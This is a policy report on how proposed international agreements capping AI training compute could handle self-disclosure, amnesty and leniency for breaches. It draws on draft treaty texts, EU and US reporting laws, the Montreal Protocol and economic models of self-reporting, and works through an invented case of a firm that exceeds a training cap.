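# Self-disclosure and amnesty for breaches of agreements that limit AI compute

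## What counts as a breach, a disclosure and a return to compliance

A compute agreement is an agreement between states that limits the amount of AI training or the number of chips used for it. Self-disclosure means that a state or firm reports its own breach before the authority finds it. Amnesty is a promise not to punish past breaches that the violator discloses, usually by a deadline. Regulators and treaty bodies in other fields have long had to decide how to treat violators who come forward, and states making a compute agreement would have to decide this too. No compute agreement is in force as of October 2026, so rules for self-disclosure and amnesty under one exist only as proposals.

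### Why chips and FLOP are the quantities to cap

A developer trains an AI model by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that it uses. A training cap is the total FLOP above which an agreement prohibits a run. The total equals the number of chips times the speed of each times the running time, so states can limit training by capping the run, controlling the chips, or doing both.

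Much of the case for regulating computing power comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which lists four properties that make computing power governable. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that use a lot of power and cooling. Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it. They are also easy to count, and their speeds are known. Finally, the supply chain is very concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Data and algorithms are much harder to control, since anyone with a copy can make another.

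Compute is only a proxy for what states care about. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, would rather limit what models can do, but say nobody can confidently predict this before training. The compute needed for a given level of capability also falls each year, by a factor of somewhere between 3 and 60 according to estimates cited in Barnett (2026), *The Closing Window*. Developers can get better results from a finished model by letting it compute for longer during inference, when the model runs. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the existing legal thresholds all ignore inference. Those thresholds, 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in a revoked American order, trigger extra duties but do not forbid anything. A run over a cap therefore breaks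 a rule about size, but that alone does not show how dangerous the resulting model is.

### How declaration and inspection work

A baseline declaration is the inventory of every covered cluster that a party submits when an agreement takes effect. A covered cluster is a set of AI chips large enough that the agreement requires it to be declared and monitored. Scher and colleagues set the threshold at anything above the computing capacity of 16 H100s, NVIDIA data-centre chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors then monitor the declared clusters, and the body that administers the agreement tracks new chips from the factory onwards. An earlier treaty text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also has states report the amount and location of their large concentrations of hardware, under a procedure that must allow for the detection of secret ones.

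*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adopts two checks from nuclear safeguards. Inspectors check correctness, which is whether what a party declared is accurate, and completeness, which is whether it declared everything it should have. Completeness is usually harder to check, because inspectors have to find undeclared buildings before they can visit them.

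The gap in what an authority knows about existing chips could be large. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect owners to declare most existing chips at the outset, with detection used to find the rest. They draw on counts by the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the remainder to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Even when the owner is known, the location may not be. A separate Epoch effort, which covered only large sites, identified facilities holding 15% of the total. With records this incomplete, an authority would depend heavily on owners coming forward, both in the first few months and afterwards.

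### Three kinds of breach

A party can breach a compute agreement by holding undeclared chips, training a model with more compute than the cap allows, or using declared chips for a forbidden purpose.

Undeclared chips are a breach even when they sit idle, because other parties cannot tell what their owner does with them. States have different motives for not declaring chips. Barnett mentions some that stockpile chips before restrictions begin, and others that would rather not open military data centres to foreigners.

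A training run over the cap can take place on declared or undeclared hardware. Unlike other breaches, it leaves a model behind.

Forbidden use covers workloads that an agreement bans for reasons other than exceeding the cap. Scher and colleagues would let owners run existing models freely under monitoring but would require approval for any training above 10^22 FLOP. A cloud company would break such an agreement if it declared a cluster for inference and then secretly trained a model with 10^23 FLOP, even though it hid no chips and stayed below the 10^24 cap.

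One scheme can involve several breaches. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a violator that does restricted research on a small secret cluster, then moves to a large monitored one for training because the secret cluster is too weak. If that violator confessed to the training but not the secret cluster, its disclosure would be accurate but incomplete. Baker and colleagues also warn that violations too small to matter separately can add up to a large one.

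A declaration can also be honest but non-compliant, as when a developer files accurate records and hopes nobody notices that they show a missing approval. This should not count as self-disclosure, because the developer has given the authority the data without telling it that there is a breach.

### An invented case

In this hypothetical case, a state belongs to an agreement that caps training at 10^24 FLOP, the figure in Scher and colleagues' draft. One of the state's firms reviews its records and finds that it trained a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The firm used 5,000 H100 chips in a declared cluster, and each chip delivered an effective 10^15 FLOP per second.

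5,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second = 5 × 10^18 FLOP per second

3 × 10^24 FLOP ÷ 5 × 10^18 FLOP per second = 6 × 10^5 seconds, or about 6.9 days

The run passed the cap after 2 × 10^5 seconds, roughly 56 hours, and was in breach for the remaining four and a half days. An inspector who came once a month could miss the entire breach.

The speed per chip comes from Scher and colleagues, who calculate that 16 H100s using low-precision arithmetic at half their peak rate need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP. They call those settings realistic but optimistic, so a real run might well take longer than a week. The size of the model is also realistic, since they estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, used the same 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

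The size of an undeclared cluster affects whether satellites can detect it. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at around 10,000 H100s, so a hidden site with half that number might stay unknown until someone revealed it.

### Whose breach it is

The same 3 × 10^24 FLOP could come from an accident, from a firm that deceived its own government, or from a government order.

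A team could exceed the limit by accident because counting FLOP involves conventions. For example, the draft treats large-scale searches for good training settings as training, and a team could leave them out of its tally in good faith. But inspectors would have reason to doubt that a counting error explained a threefold overrun.

If a firm hid the run from its government, the state may have been careless without being dishonest. The state is still responsible, because Scher and colleagues' draft requires each party not to carry out such runs and not to permit them within its jurisdiction. If the government ordered the run, the firm was only acting on its behalf, and a state that discloses the run is in effect admitting to a policy of cheating.

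Outsiders will find these situations hard to tell apart. Baker and colleagues suggest using reports as evidence. They argue that a host government should normally notice a violation on its territory before an international inspector does, so its silence would suggest complicity, while a report would suggest that the firm was to blame. This presumption is reasonable but weak, because a government may not have known about the violation, and one that ordered the run could report the firm as a rogue once discovery looked likely.

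### Who reports to whom

Most reporting today would go from firms to governments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that the EU, American and British approaches to AI have all relied on self-reported compute figures. Governments would then report to the agreement's body, a step that has a model in nuclear verification. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how states require operators of nuclear facilities to track regulated items, and how the states then report the quantities and locations.

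A firm might also report directly to the body that administers the agreement. Baker and colleagues' framework is compatible with this, since the inspected party can be a private institution or a government. Direct reporting matters most when the government ordered the breach or would suppress the report, but such governments are also the most likely to punish a firm for reporting directly.

Because the chain has two links, the firm and the state can end up in different positions. Suppose the firm in the invented case reports the run to its government in March, the government does nothing, and international inspectors find it in May. The firm has then disclosed its breach to its own authority, but the state has disclosed nothing.

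Three other kinds of report are easy to confuse with self-disclosure. A baseline declaration lists what a party holds when the rules take effect, and it is not an admission of wrongdoing. If the party left a cluster off that list and reports it eight months later, the later report is a self-disclosure. A confession after detection comes once the authority has already found the breach, for instance when inspectors ask about an odd week in the power records and the firm then admits what it did. The confession may deserve some credit for saving time, but it gives the authority much less new information. A whistleblower's report comes from an individual, typically an employee, and does not count as the firm's own disclosure even if it is entirely accurate. If the firm hears that an employee is about to report a breach and reports it first, that counts as self-disclosure, whatever the firm's motives.

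An authority may hold evidence of a breach that it has not yet analysed, or that it has analysed but kept quiet about. The violator cannot see this, and may report in good faith a week after the authority found out. Drafters would have to choose whether a report counts as self-disclosure only if it comes before the authority knows of the breach, or also if it comes later but before the authority tells the violator. The second test is fairer to the violator and easier to prove, but it also rewards a violator that confesses only because it senses an investigation.

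### Amnesty, leniency and grace periods

An amnesty waives the penalty for a breach if the party discloses it in time. For example, the agreement's body might announce that any owner who declares a hidden cluster by 30 June will face no penalty for having hidden it. Leniency reduces the penalty in return for disclosure and cooperation. In the invented case, the firm reports its run, hands over its logs and loses the right to train models for three months, rather than the year it would have faced if inspectors had caught it.

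A grace period differs from an amnesty because it sets the date on which a duty begins, so there is no earlier breach to forgive. Scher and colleagues would give parties 120 days from entry into force to register their covered clusters. A state that had registered nothing would be in breach of the registration rule only from day 121.

### Three senses of restored compliance

A state returns to compliance when it regains good standing. This can mean that it no longer legally counts as being in breach, that it has recovered the practical benefits of membership, or that its rivals believe it has stopped cheating. Under a compute agreement, the benefits of membership might include buying AI chips.

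A state can face consequences before its legal position is settled, as the history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a state that violates the treaty can lose access to peaceful nuclear technology, become diplomatically isolated and be brought before the UN Security Council. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003. Other states never universally recognised the withdrawal, and North Korea has faced sanctions and distrust even though the withdrawal's legal status is still in dispute.

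In the invented case, the agreement's body might confirm that the run is over, declare the state compliant and let it buy chips again, all on one day. A rival government could still suspect that the firm kept the model. Action against a violator can also end without a finding that it is back in good standing. Scher and colleagues' draft allows states to act against a violator, by force as a last resort, but a state must stop once it decides for itself that the threat has passed.

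Confidence is the sense that matters most to an agreement's survival, and the only one that no official body can grant by decision. It also comes in degrees. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier will never be completely certain and might have to settle for about 90%.

### Retained advantage

Retained advantage is what a violator keeps after the breach stops, such as model weights, research results or hidden chips. In the invented case, the run had finished before anyone reported it, so an order to stop would achieve nothing.

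The weights are stored in a file, which Barnett puts at about one terabyte for the leading open models. Barnett argues that a state could probably not prove to others that it had deleted every copy, even if it had. Taking away the firm's 5,000 chips would not stop the model from being used either, because a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Even if every copy were deleted, the firm's researchers would still remember which methods worked.

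Hidden chips are easier to deal with. Inspectors can count them, add them to the register or watch their destruction. A violator who discloses an undeclared cluster can therefore be left with very little, provided that the disclosure is complete and nobody has trained anything on the chips. An amnesty that offered the same terms for hidden chips and finished models would be much more generous to the model's owner.

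How much the firm in the invented case gains is debatable. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and some of comparable size are free to download, so one more model built with 2025 methods would be worth little. But they expect methods to improve before any agreement takes effect. The same compute would then produce a more capable model, which law-abiding rivals could not match under the cap. If efficiency then kept improving threefold a year, the low end of Barnett's range, a lawful run of 10^24 FLOP would catch up in about twelve months. However, the draft also restricts the research that produces such improvements, and the better those restrictions worked, the longer the violator's lead would last.

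## What draft AI agreements and AI laws say about reporting one's own breach

Scher and colleagues published the most detailed draft of a compute agreement in November 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The draft requires states to report breaches on their own territory but does not provide for lighter treatment of states that do so. By comparison, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has a procedure for states that report themselves.

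### The duty to report and halt a training run

Article IV requires a state to report a training run between 10^22 FLOP and the 10^24 cap before the run starts, and to provide the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing. The draft also sets a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement.

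Under Article IV(2)(g), a party that "discovers a training run above the designated thresholds" must report it to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would administer the agreement. The party must also halt the run if it is still going, and can resume it only with the agency's approval. For a run over the cap, approval would probably depend on the exceptions the agency can grant for work it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

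The clause sets no deadline, which is odd because the draft sets short ones elsewhere. A state has 36 hours to acknowledge another party's concern, five days to answer it, and 24 hours to let inspectors into a suspected site. The hypothetical run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP took about a week. A government that learned of it on the first day and reported it two weeks later could argue that it had met its duty to report, although it would have failed to halt the run.

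Even after the run has finished, the agency can ask for a copy of any model trained with more than 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors could use this power to study a model that a state had disclosed. But the clause does not require the firm to delete anything, so the firm could keep the original.

The word "discovers" suits a government that finds an accident or a firm's deception much better than one that ordered the run itself and so has nothing to discover. A duty to report any run that a party "knows of" would cover both cases.

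The duty also falls on the state alone. A firm would have to report to its government only if national law required it, and national law would also decide how much credit the firm got for reporting. Article IX requires each state to penalise domestic researchers and organisations for banned research, in proportion to the severity of the violation. It does not mention self-reporting.

The same article requires each state to set up a secure way to report "inadvertent discoveries", meaning research results that turn out to fall under the restrictions. Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing from the US Department of Energy's system for reporting incidents and from American instructions for handling spilled classified information. Researchers who report would have no guarantee against punishment. A similar channel for training runs would help a team that had miscounted its FLOP, and it would work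 better with such a guarantee.

### Chips missing from the register

Under Article V, the baseline declaration must give the location, type and quantity of the chips in every covered cluster, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The state then updates this register at least every 90 days.

These updates make mistakes easy to correct. A state that finds a forgotten cluster in the eighth month could add it to the next update. But a state that had hidden the cluster deliberately could do the same and say nothing about where the chips had been. Drafters could separate the two cases by requiring states to mark, in each update, any chips that should have appeared earlier and to explain the omission.

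Owners cannot lawfully get rid of hidden chips in secret. Article V forbids them to destroy AI chips without supervision, and the state must give 14 days' notice before any chips move. An owner who wants to return to compliance must therefore reveal the cluster first, without knowing the consequences.

In Appendix D, which explains how states would find existing chips, Scher and colleagues assume that many declarations will be late. Authorities would locate clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. States have 120 days to register smaller clusters, but the search for them continues into the second year. Scher and colleagues thus expect some to remain unregistered for more than a year after the deadline. An owner who came forward in the tenth month would be in breach, and neither the articles nor the appendix settles what should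 happen to that owner.

The appendix does propose financial incentives. Governments could buy chips outright, or subsidise electricity for owners who keep their chips in monitored facilities. They could also buy broken chips at a lower price so that nobody repairs them. Scher and colleagues think such programmes could account for a large fraction of the chips that a country brings under monitoring. They rate the programmes very useful for clusters of 16 to 100 H100s and somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000, but give them no role in a country's own search for clusters of 10,000 or more.

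Payment does not protect the owner from punishment, so it is not an amnesty. This matters most for smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Someone holding these chips may worry more about prosecution than about resale value. The appendix contains no offer of immunity. For this group, it relies on monitoring the black market and on sting operations, in which officials pose as buyers or sellers.

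If governments added a buyback but paid the same price in the tenth month as in the first, owners would lose nothing by waiting to see whether anyone caught them. A price that fell each month would avoid this, as would an amnesty with a fixed deadline.

Scher and colleagues are sceptical of relying on voluntary submission. They argue that some owners would refuse, and that the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. These are good reasons not to replace the search for chips with an amnesty, but they apply much less to an amnesty offered during the search, when owners can see that the chance of discovery is rising.

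### What would follow a state's confession

Article X requires the agency to give the United States and China everything it receives, without filtering, so if China reported its own breach to the agency, American officials would have the report almost immediately.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, handles this differently. Its agency would keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it decided that a run broke the treaty, in which case it would give all parties enough information to judge for themselves. This would protect a state that reported a run which turned out to be lawful, but if a state admitted a real breach, all parties would learn of it.

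Confessing a breach harms the state more if the report is public, but a secret report would be less useful to everyone else because it is unlikely to restore rivals' confidence in the state. One compromise would be to tell all parties that the breach happened and how large it was, but let only inspectors see the training code and data.

Once the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, finds a violation, Article XI(3) lets it require more monitoring or tighter restrictions, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend protective actions. Protective actions are measures to stop dangerous AI development, by force if necessary, and range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. The Council has the same options whether the state reported the violation itself or inspectors found it.

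The council may choose among these responses, so it could still be lenient. If a state promptly reported an accident, the council might ask only for extra monitoring. But a state deciding whether to report its own breach would have to guess which response the council would choose, and the most severe option is an attack.

The voting rules make this guess easier for some states than for others. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and would act only by consensus. Either could apparently block a finding against itself, so neither would need a leniency rule to escape the council's penalties. Other states would have no veto and no promise of leniency. In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, the council has 15 members and takes most decisions by majority. The great powers could lose a vote under that draft, so they would have more reason to want leniency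 written into the text.

However, a veto on the council would not rule out protective actions, because individual states can take them without the council's approval. Article II presumes that unauthorised development over the Article IV limits is aimed at creating superintelligence, and Article XII allows protective actions on credible evidence that someone is "conducting or imminently intends to conduct" work with that aim. A state that reported a run still in progress would therefore give other states evidence they could use to justify attacking it.

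The state would have some defences. Protective actions must be necessary and proportionate, and outside emergencies other states should try measures such as sanctions first. A state that had already stopped the run could also argue that it was no longer conducting one. Reporting a halted run is therefore safer than reporting an ongoing one, so governments have a reason to stop a run before they report it. Even so, the presumption has no exception for accidents or self-disclosure. Drafters could add one for any run that a party reports and halts, provided the party gives inspectors full access.

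The draft rewards cooperation more clearly once protective actions have begun. Under Article XII(7), these actions must end when any one of three conditions is met: the coalition certifies that the activity has ceased, the target verifiably surrenders or destroys its chips or other key assets, or the state taking action decides that the threat has passed. None of the conditions mentions trained models by name, so a violator might satisfy them and keep the weights.

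Article XV, on withdrawal, comes closest to offering a state something in return for cooperation. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and spend that time removing or disabling its covered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The article states that this cooperation helps the other parties avoid protective actions. A state that stays in the agreement and reports its own breach gets no equivalent assurance, although the other parties would probably rather encourage that state than one that is leaving.

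### Protection for whistleblowers

Article X makes much firmer promises to individuals. It protects employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and others who report violations in good faith, along with relatives and associates put at risk by the report. Their employers cannot dismiss them, and non-disclosure agreements cannot stop them from speaking. Other states must offer them asylum. Mistreating a whistleblower is a violation, with the same possible consequences under Article XI(3) as an illegal training run.

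The draft requires states to prevent retaliation, including civil and criminal actions. Read literally, this might protect an engineer who helped carry out an illegal run and then reported it. If so, the draft gives individuals something close to an amnesty but gives their employer nothing similar. The firm would have more reason to fear discovery, since any of its staff could report it safely, but it would gain no stated benefit from reporting first.

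Scher and colleagues also consider paying whistleblowers but leave such payments out of the articles. They note that states might see them as paying citizens to betray their own country.

### Responses that increase by degrees

Baker and colleagues set out a more gradual series of responses for when the evidence of a breach is unclear. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. If doubts remained, they would investigate the suspicious site or activity more closely, for example by checking a larger sample of its chips. They could then ask for access the agreement would not normally allow, such as permission for people to read a developer's code directly. In extreme cases, they could demand that some or all of the country's AI clusters shut down while they investigated.

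The other parties could also impose part of a penalty, or the full penalty with some probability. Baker and colleagues intend this to deter a state from committing a series of ambiguous violations that add up to a serious one.

A partial penalty of this kind differs from leniency because it is reduced to reflect doubt about the state's guilt, and a confession removes that doubt. Suppose an agreement would suspend a state's training for three months over odd power readings and for a year over a proven breach. If the agreement gave no credit for disclosure, a state with odd readings that confessed to a breach would extend its suspension from three months to a year. An agreement that reduces penalties when the evidence is weak needs to reduce them even more for disclosure, or it will encourage violators to stay silent and keep the evidence ambiguous.

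Some of the earlier steps would still be useful after a confession. In the invented case, the confession would settle whether the run had happened, but inspectors would still need to check whether it was the only one. The natural way to do so would be to look more closely at the firm's other clusters.

Baker and colleagues also apply their presumption about silent host governments to cloud companies, which rent out chips. If a cloud company reports a customer's illegal run, the customer comes under suspicion, but if the company keeps quiet about a run it should have noticed, it comes under suspicion too.

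This gives governments and cloud companies a good reason to report others. It helps a party that wants to report itself much less, because the report incriminates it. The two kinds of reporting can also conflict within one country, because a government protects its reputation by reporting a firm quickly, and the firm may then lose its chance to come forward. Drafters could count a firm's report to its government as self-disclosure by both, provided that the government passes it on within a few days.

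Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could presume a hidden violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a breach. Under such an agreement, a state that confessed to a prohibited run but kept inspectors out of the data centre would have committed a second breach.

### How the design of the limit affects disclosure

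Whether a firm has a breach to report depends on where the limit is set. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023, whose thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000. The compute-cap treaty that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed in 2023 sets the threshold at 10^21 FLOP, while the campaign group PauseAI chose 10^25. The invented run would be 3,000 times the first threshold and well below the second.

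Thresholds would also change. Miotti and Wasil would have states meet at least once a year to review theirs, and some researchers want revisions every couple of months. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the agency could change the cap immediately for 30 days if delay posed a security risk. A run could then start legally and exceed the new limit before it finished. The developer would have done nothing wrong until the limit changed, so a short grace period to report the run and stop it would be fairer than treating the report as a confession.

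Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would let developers train models above a compute threshold under strict oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the models and of the developers' security and risk management. The institutes could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable.

A breach of such a treaty might be easier to repair than a breach of a fixed cap. A developer that had skipped an audit could submit the finished model late, and the institutes could decide whether it was safe to keep. A developer that exceeds a cap cannot undo the computation.

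The quality of the audits limits this remedy. Scholefield and colleagues report that tests of AI models are still immature and that the UK's AI Security Institute does not think these tests can certify a system as safe. A late audit might uncover a dangerous model, but a clean result would not show that the breach had been harmless.

### The Montreal Protocol's procedure

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a non-compliance procedure that lets a state report itself. A state that concludes it cannot comply fully, despite its best efforts in good faith, may write to the treaty's secretariat and explain why. A committee drawn from the parties considers the case and makes recommendations, and the full meeting of the parties decides what to do.

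The parties can offer technical help, training and money. They can also issue a caution or suspend some of the state's rights under the treaty, including rights to trade in the controlled chemicals. In practice, they often agree a plan with the state that sets yearly targets for returning to compliance. The state remains in breach while it carries out the plan.

Russia tested the procedure in 1995, when it warned that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending its use of several of these chemicals. The other parties supported international funding for Russia's phase-out, on condition that it made progress and reported properly. They also restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals.

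This approach would suit some breaches of a compute agreement. A poor state might not be able to find every covered cluster within 120 days, and it would need inspectors and money more than punishment. Scher and colleagues already allow states to ask for outside help with the search, so a procedure for states that expect to miss the deadline would be a small addition.

The Montreal procedure suits a deliberate training run much less well, because it is for states that tried to comply and failed, and money does not address the motives of a state that wanted a more powerful model. Returning to compliance over several years can make sense for a country that uses banned chemicals, since each further year of use adds to the damage gradually, but a firm that exceeds a training cap may have its model within a week.

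### Reporting duties now in force

The EU and some American states already require AI developers to report to the authorities. Their laws use FLOP thresholds to decide who must report, not to cap training.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. This notification declares lawful activity. A developer would breach the Act by failing to notify on time, and would disclose that breach by notifying late.

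The Act treats such a disclosure differently depending on who sets the fine. When national authorities fine companies under its general rules, they must consider how far a company cooperated and whether it reported the infringement itself. A separate article lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the developer has made, but not whether the developer reported itself. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it could still give credit for self-reporting, but no rule guarantees it.

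California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Both laws require reports of dangerous events, such as a developer losing control of a model, but the size of a training run is not an incident under either.

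The invented run would trigger none of these duties, because 3 × 10^24 FLOP is below every threshold. Governments that joined a compute agreement with a cap of 10^24 FLOP would need new laws requiring their own firms to report breaches.

### Talks between the United States and China

Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge of an agreement. In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI, Axios reported. The next exchange is due by November, when Asia-Pacific leaders meet in Shenzhen.

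The two countries have not agreed on a compute limit, so neither the channel nor the November meeting can deal with breaches of one yet. If they did agree on a limit, the channel might be a quick way to report a breach, but they would have to define "incident" broadly enough to include a training run that exceeds the limit without causing any visible harm.

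## Economic models of when a violator reports itself

Economists have modelled self-reporting since the 1980s, usually by polluting firms. They compare a violator's expected losses from confessing and from staying silent, then calculate how much an authority should reduce the penalty for confessing. Compute agreements complicate this calculation because the violator may have a valuable model to give up, and a state may face no enforceable penalty.

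### The basic condition for reporting

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, set out the standard model. An authority inspects each party with probability p, and an inspection always shows whether the party has broken the rules. A violator that stays silent pays a penalty F if the authority inspects it and nothing otherwise, so its expected penalty is pF. A violator that reports itself pays a smaller penalty r for certain and avoids inspection. It will therefore report if

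r ≤ pF

If a violator faces a 30% chance of inspection and a penalty of 100, its expected penalty for staying silent is 30. It would report itself only if doing so reduced the penalty to less than 30.

The same comparison also determines who breaks the rules. Without self-reporting, a party commits a breach if it gains at least 30. If the authority sets r at 30, or just below to break the tie, the expected penalty for a breach stays practically the same, so the same parties commit breaches but now report them. Setting r at 10 would also produce reports, but parties that stood to gain between 10 and 30 would start to break the rules.

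The authority benefits because it has fewer firms to inspect. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 firms commit a breach and the authority inspects 30% of the firms that have not reported one. Without self-reporting, it inspects 300 firms. If all 200 violators report, it inspects 30% of the remaining 800, or 240.

The discount for reporting is F − r, which equals (1 − p)F when r is set at pF. If F is 100, the discount is 70 when the chance of detection is 30%, but only 10 when the chance is 90%. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that the reduction for confessing should be large when the police have little evidence and small when they already have a lot. Under a compute agreement, the owner of a hidden cluster that no satellite had detected would get a much larger discount than a firm whose power records inspectors had already requested.

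How much effort a confession saves depends on how the authority looks for breaches. Confessions save little when monitoring is constant. Police who watch a road all day have to be there whether or not some drivers confess, and permanent meters in declared clusters would likewise have to keep running. Confessions save the most when the authority knows that somebody has broken the rules but not who, because a single confession ends the search. The authority could be in this position if a model appeared online that nobody could have trained lawfully.

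A violator might also admit a small breach to hide a larger one. In a version of the model with several offences, Kaplow and Shavell find that the authority should keep inspecting parties that admit to lesser breaches, though less often than parties that admit to nothing. Suppose the maximum penalty is 100, and the reduced penalties for confessing are 30 for an illegal training run and 10 for an idle undeclared cluster. The authority should inspect a party that admits only to the cluster with probability (30 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10), or about 22%. If that party had also trained a model, it would face a certain penalty of 10 and a 22% chance of another 90, for an expected penalty of 30, the same as for a full confession.

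In the model, a party that admits to the worst offence needs no inspection, because it has nothing worse to hide. Inspectors could not assume this under a compute agreement, because a state that admits to one illegal run may be hiding another.

Kaplow and Shavell recognise that many violators stay silent in practice. Authorities often offer discounts that are too small. Some violators underestimate the risk of detection or do not know that they have broken a rule, while others know that their own risk is unusually low. For example, if most violators face a 30% chance of detection but one state has built its data centre inside a mountain and puts its own chance at 5%, that state will confess only if doing so reduces its penalty to at most 5% of the full amount. Offering everyone those terms would weaken deterrence for the others.

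### The costs of enforcement and the value of early clean-up

Kaplow and Shavell's basic model assumes that penalties cost nothing to impose. Malik (1993) dropped this assumption and allowed for inaccurate audits. According to Heyes's survey *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (2000), Malik found that under self-reporting an authority needs to audit firms less often but has to punish them more often, so the overall effect on welfare is ambiguous. Self-reporting is most useful when audits are expensive and the maximum penalty is low, and least useful when penalties are expensive to impose or monitoring is already very accurate.

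Kaplow and Shavell find a similar limit when each case costs something to process. If an inspection costs 10 and the chance of inspection is 30%, each confession saves an average of 3 in inspection costs. But there is a 70% chance that the authority would otherwise have missed the case and not had to process it. Self-reporting therefore saves money only if processing a case costs less than about 4.3.

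Searching for secret data centres would be expensive, which is a reason to encourage self-reporting under a compute agreement. But punishing states is also expensive. A government that stops selling chips to a violator loses the revenue, and more confessions would mean more such penalties.

Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, adds the benefits of cleaning up after a violation. A firm that hides a chemical spill cleans it up only if the authority catches it, whereas a firm that reports the spill always cleans up as much as is worthwhile. If the chance of detection is 30%, reporting raises the chance of a clean-up from 30% to 100%. Innes also finds that the authority can threaten violators that don't report with harsher penalties at no cost, so it needs less enforcement effort to achieve a given level of deterrence.

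For an illegal training run, cleaning up might mean securing the model's weights before anyone copies them. A report in the first week could make this possible, but one a year later probably could not. This is a reason to give early reports a larger discount than late ones.

Harsh penalties for a violation can keep it from being fixed. In a model by Livernois and McKenna (1999), which Heyes also covers, firms' pollution-control machines sometimes break down, and a firm that reports a breakdown has to repair the machine. If the fine for a breakdown is too high, firms hide breakdowns and more machines stay broken. The fine for hiding a breakdown therefore needs to be well above the fine for having one.

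### When disclosure means giving up an advantage

None of these conditions includes the value of an advantage that the violator has kept and must hand over. The extension below is this report's own calculation, not a published result.

Suppose a violator holds an advantage worth k, such as a trained model, and inspectors take it away whether the violator reports the breach or they detect it. A violator that reports loses r and keeps nothing. One that stays silent loses F with probability p and keeps k with probability 1 − p. Reporting therefore pays only if

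r ≤ pF − (1 − p)k

If p is 0.3, F is 100 and k is 20, the highest penalty that a violator would accept is 30 − 14 = 16. If k is 50, the result is 30 − 35 = −5, so no penalty is low enough. The authority would have to pay the violator 5 to confess. Even a full amnesty, with r at zero, works only if

p ≥ k ÷ (F + k)

With k at 50, the chance of detection would have to be at least 50 ÷ 150, or one third.

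The table gives the highest penalty that would still produce a report when F is 100.

| Chance of detection | k = 0 | k = 20 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | none | none | none |
| 30% | 30 | 16 | none | none |
| 50% | 50 | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| 70% | 70 | 64 | 55 | 40 |

Better detection helps because it raises the expected penalty for silence and makes the violator less likely to keep its advantage. Raising F would also help. With k at 50 and a 30% chance of detection, a full amnesty would start to work once F reached about 117.

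The arithmetic assumes that the violator is risk-neutral, so it treats a 30% chance of losing 100 as equivalent to a certain loss of 30. A more cautious violator would accept a certain penalty somewhat above 30 to avoid the risk. The arithmetic also assumes that the violator knows the chance of detection and values its advantage the same no matter when it loses it.

The assumption that detection leads to forfeiture is more doubtful, because a violator could hide a copy of its model. If inspectors recovered every copy from violators that confessed but none from those they caught, the condition would become r ≤ pF − k. With k at 20, the highest workable penalty would then fall from 16 to 10.

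An authority could make reporting more attractive by taking models from violators it catches and letting those that confess keep theirs. With k at 20, the highest workable penalty would rise to 36. But a violator that confessed would in effect have bought the right to keep an illegal model.

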